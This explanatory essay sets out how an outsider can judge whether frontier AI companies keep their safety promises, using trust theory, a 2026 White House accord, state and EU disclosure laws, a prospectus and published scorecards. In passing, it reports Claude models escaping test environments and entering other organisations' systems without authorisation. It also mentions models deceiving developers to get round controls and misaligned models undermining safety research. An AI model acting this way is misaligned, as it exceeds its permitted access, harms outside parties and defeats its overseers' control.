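# Judging whether an AI company can be trusted from incomplete public information

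## What does it mean to call an AI company trustworthy?

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI models, and nearly everyone affected by those models is an outsider. Outsiders cannot sit in on launch meetings or read internal test logs, so they judge a company by what it publishes, what the law makes it disclose, and what journalists, independent testers and former employees reveal. A company is trustworthy when it is able and disposed to do what others rely on it to do, whether or not they trust it. This definition is awkward to apply to a real promise.

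On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a brief accord with President Trump at the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to run internal controls on its models, keep a team that checks those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. Suppose a pension fund analyst must use the accord, the company's published documents and press coverage to judge whether one of the signers will keep its promise about the outside auditor.

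The accord gives the analyst little to hold the company to. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* noted that it has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. Several signers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had promised outside evaluation before, so appointing an auditor would prove little by itself. A company could hire a friendly consultancy, give it a week, and truthfully announce that it had kept its promise. Before the analyst can estimate how likely the company is to keep its promise, she has to decide what would count as keeping it.

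### The documents she will read

The accord is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a company to make. The companies had made others at the White House in July 2023 and at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and G42 have also published frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites. A company can rewrite its own framework without asking anyone, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds this weakness across the leading developers' voluntary commitments.

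A developer usually publishes a system card, sometimes called a model card, with each new model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) observed that there can be few details about how the developer reached the results. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why, so readers can challenge the reasoning as well as the numbers.

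Commitments and frameworks contain mainly promises about later conduct, while system cards and risk reports contain mainly claims about existing models. A company can make honest claims but fail to keep its promises, or the reverse, and the analyst needs different evidence to judge each.

### Trust is an attitude

The signers of the accord agreed that companies should develop AI in a way that builds public trust. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had attributed the public's poor opinion of AI to "a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades (quoted in Willison, 2026). Both statements are about how people feel towards companies, not whether the companies deserve more trust.

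In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on audit, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to framing the problem this way. She argued that trust is an attitude, and that people can hold attitudes the evidence doesn't support. Her example was a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. The 90% figure doesn't help anyone choose a surgeon. Surveys about AI have the same limit. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", with "no", "not sure" and "yes" as the possible answers. Even a large share of "yes" answers would not help an analyst judge a company, because the respondents have seen no more of it than she has, and probably less.

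Trustworthiness is a property of the company. O'Neill argued that it is much harder to measure than trust because the untrustworthy have to hide what they are, since a visibly untrustworthy promise fails at once. A company's statement is therefore poor evidence if the company could make it just as easily without meaning it. She recommends looking for honesty, competence and reliability in the particular matter at hand, and giving or refusing trust accordingly.

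The political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as "encapsulated interest" in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), in a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. In his account, I trust you because I think you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reason to take my interests into account. On this view, an analyst can ask what the company stands to lose without judging its character.

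That works well for a bank that renews a large software contract every year, but badly for a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with the company's model, because the hospital may never have been a customer and so may have no business to withdraw. Courts, voters and legislators can give the company a reason to care about such people, but the company then behaves well only while that outside pressure lasts.

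A promise creates a commitment, which shared interest alone does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out Katherine Hawley's view that trust differs from mere reliance because it concerns commitments. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I rely on her, but I have no grounds to feel betrayed on the day she brings less. I would if she had promised to feed me. Most writers on trust have individual people in mind, though the philosopher Karen Jones explicitly included firms among the things one can trust. The signers of the accord have made a commitment, and a signer that never lets an auditor examine its controls will have broken its word, even if the law allows it.

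### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Management researchers have a more detailed account of what makes someone worth trusting. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. They then reviewed existing research on what makes a party seem worth that risk and settled on three characteristics.

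Ability covers the skills and competence that let a party have influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which it wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would have no integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejected that principle. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes whoever brings him bad news, his staff can predict his reaction, so they stop telling him bad news.

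Each of the three is a matter of degree, and a company can be strong on one and weak on another. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to put risk policies in place for their most advanced models by 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. These companies can train large and capable models, which is harder than writing a policy in nine months, so the shortfall is hard to attribute to lack of ability. It counts against their integrity, but how much is debatable, because "every component" is a strict test, the group that applied it campaigns for tougher safeguards, and xAI did have a framework out that February.

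Benevolence is the hardest of the three to apply to a company. Mayer and colleagues were describing one person's trust in another at work, and their example of benevolence was a mentor's attachment to a protégé. Companies have no such attachment to strangers. The nearest equivalent is probably giving some weight in decisions to people who don't pay the company and can't sue it, but outsiders rarely see the deliberations that would show this.

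Mayer and colleagues predicted that integrity would matter most early in a relationship, before the parties have dealt with each other enough to judge benevolence. Most outsiders never get past that stage with an AI company. The prediction is about how trust forms, so using it as a rule for judging firms extends it beyond its original purpose, but it suggests that the analyst should focus on the company's record of doing what it said it would do.

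### Trustworthy for what?

O'Neill, in *Which comes first*, an essay for the BBC, remarked that she might trust a teacher to teach her children maths but not to drive the school minibus. Philosophers express this with the formula "A trusts B to do X." The sentence "This company is trustworthy" leaves out both A and X. So does any single overall grade, such as the C+ that was the top grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard, as reported in WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). For companies in a race, it also helps to specify the pressure under which B has to do X.

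Hardin's account of trust fits the handling of user data well. Customers rely on an AI company to keep their files private, and a leak would lose it contracts, so its interests mostly match theirs.

An analyst can infer very little about how a company handles incident reporting from its good data protection. When a model breaks into somebody else's system during a test, the owners of that system and the wider public rely on the company to report it. Reporting embarrasses the company and may lead to a lawsuit, whereas the company may face no consequences for staying silent if nobody else has noticed.

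Pausing is harder still, because a company that pauses loses revenue and market position to rivals that do not. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This is some evidence of willingness to pause, and stronger evidence than a speech would be, because holding back a finished product is expensive. But delaying one model is only weak evidence that a company would stop for half a year while a competitor released products.

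Anthropic's record shows how much the exact wording matters. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company removed its commitment to pause even if others carried on. Yet Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI), endorsed a possible pause in September 2026. These positions are compatible, because a company may be ready to stop if its rivals stop but unwilling to stop alone. Asking only whether it can be relied on "to pause" will therefore produce a muddled answer.

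The analyst can improve the question about the auditor in the same way, by asking whether, in the last weeks before an important launch, the company will give an evaluator it does not control enough time to do the work, and whether it will let bad findings delay the release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with a model called Astra before release but gave it only four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted states that at least 20 are often necessary. In OpenAI's defence, it fell only one day short of the agreement, and SecureBio was able to publish the fact. The episode is still better evidence of how a company will treat its auditors than another signature on an accord.

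### Safe, transparent and well-meaning companies

Trustworthiness is different from safety, though people often use "trustworthy" to mean safe. Safety depends on what happens, so a company can be safe by luck or because its models are too weak to do much damage. A company can also be unsafe but still trustworthy in some respects. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. The companies were not safe on those occasions, and nobody should have relied on them to contain their models. But the disclosures are some reason to rely on them to report such incidents, at least the kinds they are willing to admit.

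Transparency is closer to trustworthiness, and some writers nearly equate the two. Schneier and Sanders, in *Trust Issues in AI*, called the corporate AI world "closed, and thus untrustworthy", arguing that a few firms decide in secret, and for their own benefit, how to train their models. The conclusion doesn't follow from secrecy alone, because a closed company may still keep its promises. But secrecy is a good reason to withhold trust, since it deprives outsiders of the evidence they would need.

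A company can be open about its commitments and still drop them. When Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment, it published long and detailed reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts this with companies that weakened their frameworks without clear justification. Between February and August 2025, for instance, xAI added discretionary language to a policy that had stated what the company "would" do. The paper acknowledges that such changes may reflect learning, or may alter only the public text and not internal practice, but objects that outsiders can't tell without an explanation. Anthropic's readers could tell, but anyone who had been counting on the old commitment still lost it.

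O'Neill is also wary of transparency as a remedy. A company can be transparent by publishing documents that most people will not find or will be unable to assess. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) makes a narrower demand that seems closer to right: developers should behave in ways that others can verify, through audits and the sharing of incidents, so that trustworthy developers can show that they are trustworthy.

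Good intentions aren't enough to make a company trustworthy either. Olson quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who had no doubt that Amodei was sincere in proposing new regulation and added that the proposals would also be good for Amodei's business. Anthropic's leaders had left OpenAI over safety, and by September 2026 they were preparing to raise an expected $100 billion from investors. Even if they are sincere, we don't know what the company will do when caution and revenue conflict. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar problem on a smaller scale, in which a mentor wishes his protégé well but doesn't know whom in the firm to talk to, and damages the career he meant to help.

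### What it costs to be wrong

O'Neill gave examples of both misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust. Investors, including professionals, handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who wrongly mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles. How sure one should be before relying on a company depends on which mistake would do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the company keeps a given promise, *L* the loss from relying on it when it fails, and *G* the loss from refusing to rely on it when it would have delivered. Relying on the company is the better choice when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *G*). If the two losses are equal, *p* must be above 50%. If the loss from misplaced trust is nineteen times the loss from misplaced mistrust, *p* must be above 95%. Two people can therefore read the same documents, agree on *p* and rightly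 act differently because they stand to lose different amounts.

A customer who trusts an untrustworthy AI company may end up with leaked files or an AI agent that does damage on their network. If the customer rejects a trustworthy company, they go without a useful tool or buy from a worse supplier.

Employees stake their careers and reputations on whether an AI company can be trusted. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critical essay about Anthropic that urged staff and potential recruits to stop giving the company special credit for its mission. Defenders reply that leaders in a fast-changing field must sometimes change their minds. A researcher who wrongly believes the critics gives up a chance to improve safety from inside the company, while one who wrongly dismisses them may spend years helping to build something she thinks is dangerous.

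Investors can lose money when an AI company keeps its safety promises to the public. Global markets dipped when the four developers endorsed a possible pause. Shareholders who assume such promises are empty may be unprepared for that loss, and those who accept them without question may have paid for a reputation that an incident can destroy.

Legislators decide for everyone else. If they wrongly believe that companies will police themselves, they rely on an accord without penalties instead of a law, at a time when more than seven in ten American voters prefer candidates who back stricter guardrails, according to a Quinnipiac poll that Eastland cites. Disbelieving honest warnings from the companies can delay regulation that would make trusting them less necessary. This was a risk in September 2026, when critics of the leading developers, among them the White House adviser David Sacks, treated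 the companies' own calls for oversight as an attempt to write rules that would lock in their lead. Olson concluded that distrust of the companies made swift oversight unlikely.

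## What can an outsider see, and how far can each source be relied on?

An analyst who wants to know whether a company will give its outside auditor enough time can use seven kinds of public evidence: company posts and system cards, disclosures that AI laws require, securities filings, court records, outside test results, journalism, and statements by current and former staff. For each, she can ask who chose to release it, what consequences its author would face for a false statement, whether anyone can check it, and what is usually missing.

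### Company posts and system cards

A company chooses what to include in its posts and system cards and when to publish them. Outsiders can rerun some of the tests on the released model, but not the ones that used an earlier version, a private set of questions or the company's internal tools. These documents usually leave out which tests nobody ran, what staff disagreed about in the results, and how much time the testers had.

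Suppose a company would gain *G* from a false claim and lose *F* if somebody exposed it, and the chance of exposure is *q*. The company benefits from lying, on average, when *G* is greater than *q* × *F*. For a blog post about an internal test, *q* is low because hardly anyone outside could show that the claim was false, and *F* is mostly embarrassment. Repeating the claim in a document that could lead to fines or lawsuits raises *F*. It also raises *q*, because investors' lawyers or a state attorney general have a reason to investigate. Some companies that would have posted the false claim on a blog will leave it out of the riskier document, so a claim that appears there deserves more weight.

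Documents that carry legal penalties for false statements tend to be more accurate than blog posts, but they are often vaguer, because company lawyers delete what they can't prove and soften the rest. For example, a statement that a company "may consider" a pause can hardly be false.

Bad news in a company's blog post is easier to believe than good news, since a company rarely gains by inventing an embarrassing failure and admitting one can be expensive. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, noted that Anthropic told investors its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Anthropic's account of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems is therefore better evidence than a post about how safe Claude is. This applies more to specific failures than to general alarm, because warnings about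 how powerful the next model will be also serve as advertising.

### Disclosures that AI laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

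The analyst would look for information about the auditor in that last item. It won't settle her question, because a company could name the auditor without saying how many days the auditor had for the evaluation.

Other information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, by default every three months. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year.

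The definition of an incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed would probably not have qualified. If they didn't, Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, which counts more in its favour than a required disclosure would.

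SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The ban covers blog posts as well as formal reports. But "catastrophic" means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. The ban doesn't cover a false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers. Since a system card can double as the transparency report, SB 53 may penalize false or misleading statements in some parts of the document but not in others.

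The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a company of this size, though a public lawsuit over lying about safety might.

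A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty, so frameworks are no longer purely voluntary in California, but the company still writes the terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and that most companies use phrases like "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing. The threat of a fine gives companies another reason to keep those phrases.

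New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company could be in breach of it in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its extra duties apply to developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists safety plans, transparency reports and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the requirements. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the large developers.

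Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, but private citizens will not. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the earlier maximums as $10 million and $30 million. Legislators also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final version. An audit requirement would have given the analyst the legal backing that the White House accord lacks.

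The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and signing the code is one way for a developer to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories must send the EU AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to manage the risk.

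The Act itself sets the fines, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable that legislators adopted in 2024, the European Commission could impose them on these developers from 2 August 2026. Anthropic took in $35 billion over the year to September 2026, and 3% of that would be about $1 billion. A company therefore has far more to lose by misleading the AI Office than by misleading California, but outsiders can't read most of what it tells the office.

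### What a stock-market prospectus is for

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which contains a prospectus for investors. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially, then published the filing on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that Mint put at $81.3 billion.

The prospectus sets out the company's finances, governance and executive pay. It must also include a section on "risk factors", the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. The federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the company to explain how each risk affects it or its shares. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

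False statements in a registration statement can be very expensive. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets anyone who acquired the shares sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted a required one, unless they knew about it when they bought. They can sue every director and everyone who signed. If a false statement cost Anthropic's new shareholders 1% of what they paid, they would lose about $813 million.

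The plain facts in the filing are unusually reliable. In thezvi's reading, the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, found around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. Both facts matter to the auditor because they show who could overrule a decision to delay a launch and how badly the company needs continuing revenue.

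The risk factors need more careful reading. They fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of Anthropic's rival SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and of harm so great that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. These pages are not necessarily a confession, because companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

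They do so partly because a warning protects the company that gives it. Under a doctrine that courts call "bespeaks caution", investors can't win a lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if it came with specific enough warnings. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* describes a lawsuit that investors brought against the database company MongoDB after its share price fell. A judge dismissed the case in April 2026 because MongoDB had specifically warned that customers might use its main product less than expected. Congress created a similar protection by statute but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic's prospectus depends on the courts' version. Careless and careful companies both want this protection, so the presence of a warning does little to distinguish them.

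The limits of this protection make some wording more informative. Boilerplate that would fit any company doesn't provide it. In February 2026 a court let investors proceed against Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, which had warned that its margins would fall but hadn't said how much they differed between its older and newer products. The same month an appeals court allowed a case against Funko, which had warned that inventory and warehouse problems could occur. Investors alleged that the problems were already happening, and the court held that such a warning implies they have not yet occurred.

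Anthropic wrote that misaligned models could undermine its safety research. If they had already done so, it took a legal risk by describing this as only a possibility. It also wrote that its models produce a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Because that statement describes the present, it is more useful to an analyst than pages of hypothetical disasters.

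The prospectus is written for shareholders, so it leaves a lot out. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that it counts harms to the public only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic also played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Mint connected the filing's "virtuous cycle", in which Claude helps build its successors, with critics' charge that the company is racing towards self-improving AI.

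### Courts, testers and reporters

Court records become public through a dispute, so neither side controls the whole file. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to expose the lie. But some documents in a court file are much more reliable than others. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a judge who lets a case proceed, as in Funko's, has only assumed for now that they are true. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) cites wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google. The claims in those suits should count as allegations until a court makes findings or internal documents emerge, and many cases settle before either happens.

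Outside testers usually need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the company decides which version they get and for how long. SecureBio's four days with Astra would have looked like an ordinary external test if SecureBio hadn't disclosed the timing. Once a model is on sale, anyone can repeat a public benchmark on it, so a false result is easy to expose. Tests can still miss capabilities. Anthropic conceded in its filing that some may come to light only after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Reviewers can learn more when a company shows them confidential material, but their readers have to take that evidence on trust.

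Journalists can publish what a company would prefer to hide, but they can't force anyone to answer and often can't name their sources. A false story can lead to a libel suit or a humiliating correction, but smaller errors are common even when the source is a public document. Nolan gave the length of Anthropic's filing as roughly 300 pages, Boston 25 News as 335 and The New Republic as 400. These differences don't matter much to the analyst, because she can open the filing herself. She can't do that when a story rests on two unnamed employees, so she should look for a second outlet with different sources, or for a detail that the company has confirmed.

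### When a company gives something up

Actions can be better evidence than any document. A costly signal is an act that a sincere company would find worthwhile and an insincere one would not. Both would weigh what they give up against the reputation they expect to gain, but the sincere company also values the principle itself. The act therefore separates them only if the company gives up more than it expects to gain in reputation, but less than that gain plus the value a sincere company places on the principle. If it gives up less than this range, both kinds of company would act, and if it gives up more, neither would.

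Endorsing a possible pause fails this test because a company loses almost nothing by doing so until the conditions for the pause are met. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such call depends on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and that what would trigger the pause is left open.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to dismiss. The company refused to allow every lawful military use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost the contract as a result. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating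 against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The refusal was arguably good marketing. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and the refusal gave it a better story than advertising could. Its revenue also grew enormously in the following months, so losing the contract did not ruin it. But the company couldn't have counted on that in February, and in October it told investors that the dispute might do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

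Anthropic's conduct after refusing became more costly is more informative than the original refusal. A company that only wanted publicity could have settled once it had the headlines, but Anthropic was still fighting eight months later. It had a commercial motive to get the designation lifted, but accepting the Pentagon's terms would probably have done that faster. On balance, the episode is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will lose money to keep a limit it has publicly set.

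The company's limit on military use was narrow. When pressed about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticised the company's military work. Refusing the Pentagon also did not mean letting a rival release a better model first, which is the pressure an auditor's bad findings would create.

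### What limits staff testimony

Employees know how much time the testers had and who objected. In a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know about risks. A California Assembly committee analysis quoted the letter. Outsiders hear from few employees, and those few are not a representative sample.

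Some former employees have signed non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid them to criticise the company. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but judged that the company had undermined it by actively enforcing such an agreement. Anyone who had read only the policy would have thought too well of Meta. These agreements also make silence hard to interpret, because an outsider can't tell whether former employees have no complaints or are forbidden to voice them.

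Equity gives staff another reason to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign a non-disparagement agreement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the provision should never have been in the documents. The company then released former staff from most of these agreements. Even without a threat, an employee whose savings are in company stock loses money if her criticism is believed. For this reason, praise from staff who hold shares is weak evidence compared with their criticism.

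Self-selection can bias the accounts of both current and former employees. People join a company partly because they approve of it, and those who leave may have lost faith in its safety work or may only have had a dispute about promotion. Reporters then quote whoever is willing to talk. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026. If twenty former employees of a company that size condemned it in public, thirty colleagues could agree with them, or three thousand. The analyst will learn more from what the twenty describe than from how many they are, especially if they give dates, documents and meetings that someone else can confirm.

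SB 53 helps a little by barring developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. They don't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, and the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries of reports to the attorney general.

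### The sources ranked

The table ranks the sources by how believable a specific factual claim from each one is when nothing else supports it. The order in the middle is debatable, and an employee who produces documents would move up several rows.

| Rank | Source | Who chose to release it? | What would a false statement cost? | Can anyone check it? | What is usually missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
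| 1 | Facts stated in a prospectus | The company, as a condition of selling shares | Lawsuits by shareholders against directors and signers | Auditors check the accounts | Harm to anyone except shareholders |
| 2 | Sworn testimony and court findings | The parties and the judge | Prosecution for perjury | The opposing side | Sealed papers, and anything nobody sued over |
| 3 | Outside test results | The company before a model's release, the tester afterwards | The tester's reputation | Others can repeat tests on released models | Internal versions, and tests that needed more time |
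| 4 | Disclosures under AI laws | The company, under a legal duty | Up to $1 million per violation in California, up to 3% of turnover in the EU | Regulators, in part | Incident reports and internal-use assessments |
| 5 | Journalism | Reporters and their sources | Libel suits and corrections | Other reporters, if the sources are not secret | The sources' names and motives |
| 6 | Staff statements | The individual | Lawsuits, lost equity, a damaged career | Colleagues, sometimes | Everyone who stayed quiet |
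| 7 | Company posts and system cards | The company | Mainly reputation, except for claims about catastrophic risk | Rarely | Tests not run, internal dissent, time spent |

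## How do scorecards turn public documents into grades?

To compare the signers of the White House accord, the analyst would have to read hundreds of system cards, frameworks and policies. Several research teams have already done much of this reading and published the results as scorecards. A scorecard grades several companies on a fixed list of points, called indicators. Each team chooses indicators, gathers evidence, scores it and combines the scores, and a company's final grade depends on the team's choices at each step.

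Four scorecards cover most of the leading developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept their commitments, which the first companies made in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index graded nine companies on overall safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose about their flagship models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

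### Choosing the indicators

The 2023 White House document gave no test for whether a company had kept its promises, so Wang and colleagues split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the document's own wording. In the seventh commitment, on societal risks, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and work to manage the risks of AI. The first four promises became four indicators, but the last, which was the broadest, got no indicator of its own.

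Each indicator then needed a pass mark. A company passed on trust and safety if it identified a trust and safety team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Safety research was easier, and 12 of the 16 companies passed. Anthropic and Apple both scored 50% for the whole commitment, but Anthropic passed on safety research and protecting children, while Apple passed on safety research and privacy. Anyone who saw only the scores might think the companies had done the same things.

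SaferAI took its 65 criteria from the risk management literature, so it checks whether a framework sets a maximum acceptable risk, names someone responsible for each risk, and provides for audits. The Transparency Index has 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model (such as training data and energy), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use after release.

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard covers the widest range of topics, though it has only 37 indicators. They cover benchmark results, safety incidents, military work, whistleblowing and lobbying. One records whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could decline to endorse that call without breaking any promise, so this indicator measures agreement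 with a policy more than trustworthiness.

The analyst wants to know how a company will treat its outside auditor. A few of these indicators come close to her question, so their scores will help her more than any company's overall grade. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for external audit because its framework promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. OpenAI got 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. All 12 companies got 0% on whether they promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

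### Gathering the evidence

Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly so that companies could control their own scores by deciding what to publish. SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks. In an earlier edition they counted every public document, but they stopped because a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned, and because large companies publish much more than small ones.

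The Future of Life Institute also used news reports, lawsuits, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. It could not verify most company claims and had to assume official reports were true. Its evidence is broader than Wang's, but a reader has to trust both the companies and the Institute's selection of stories about them.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own disclosures. Seven did, and the team wrote reports for six others. For those six, the team also ran an AI agent over the same public sources. The agent found relevant information the team had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on an average of 8. So even careful researchers can record "no evidence" when the evidence is on the company's website.

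### Scoring the evidence

In the White House study, two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each, and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores before discussing the rest with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who awarded points at random, at the rate the companies earned them, would agree about half the time, so the result is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. The scorers for the Transparency Index, who had stricter definitions, agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 scores.

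SaferAI used a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. One researcher scored three of the four parts of each framework, another scored the fourth, on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

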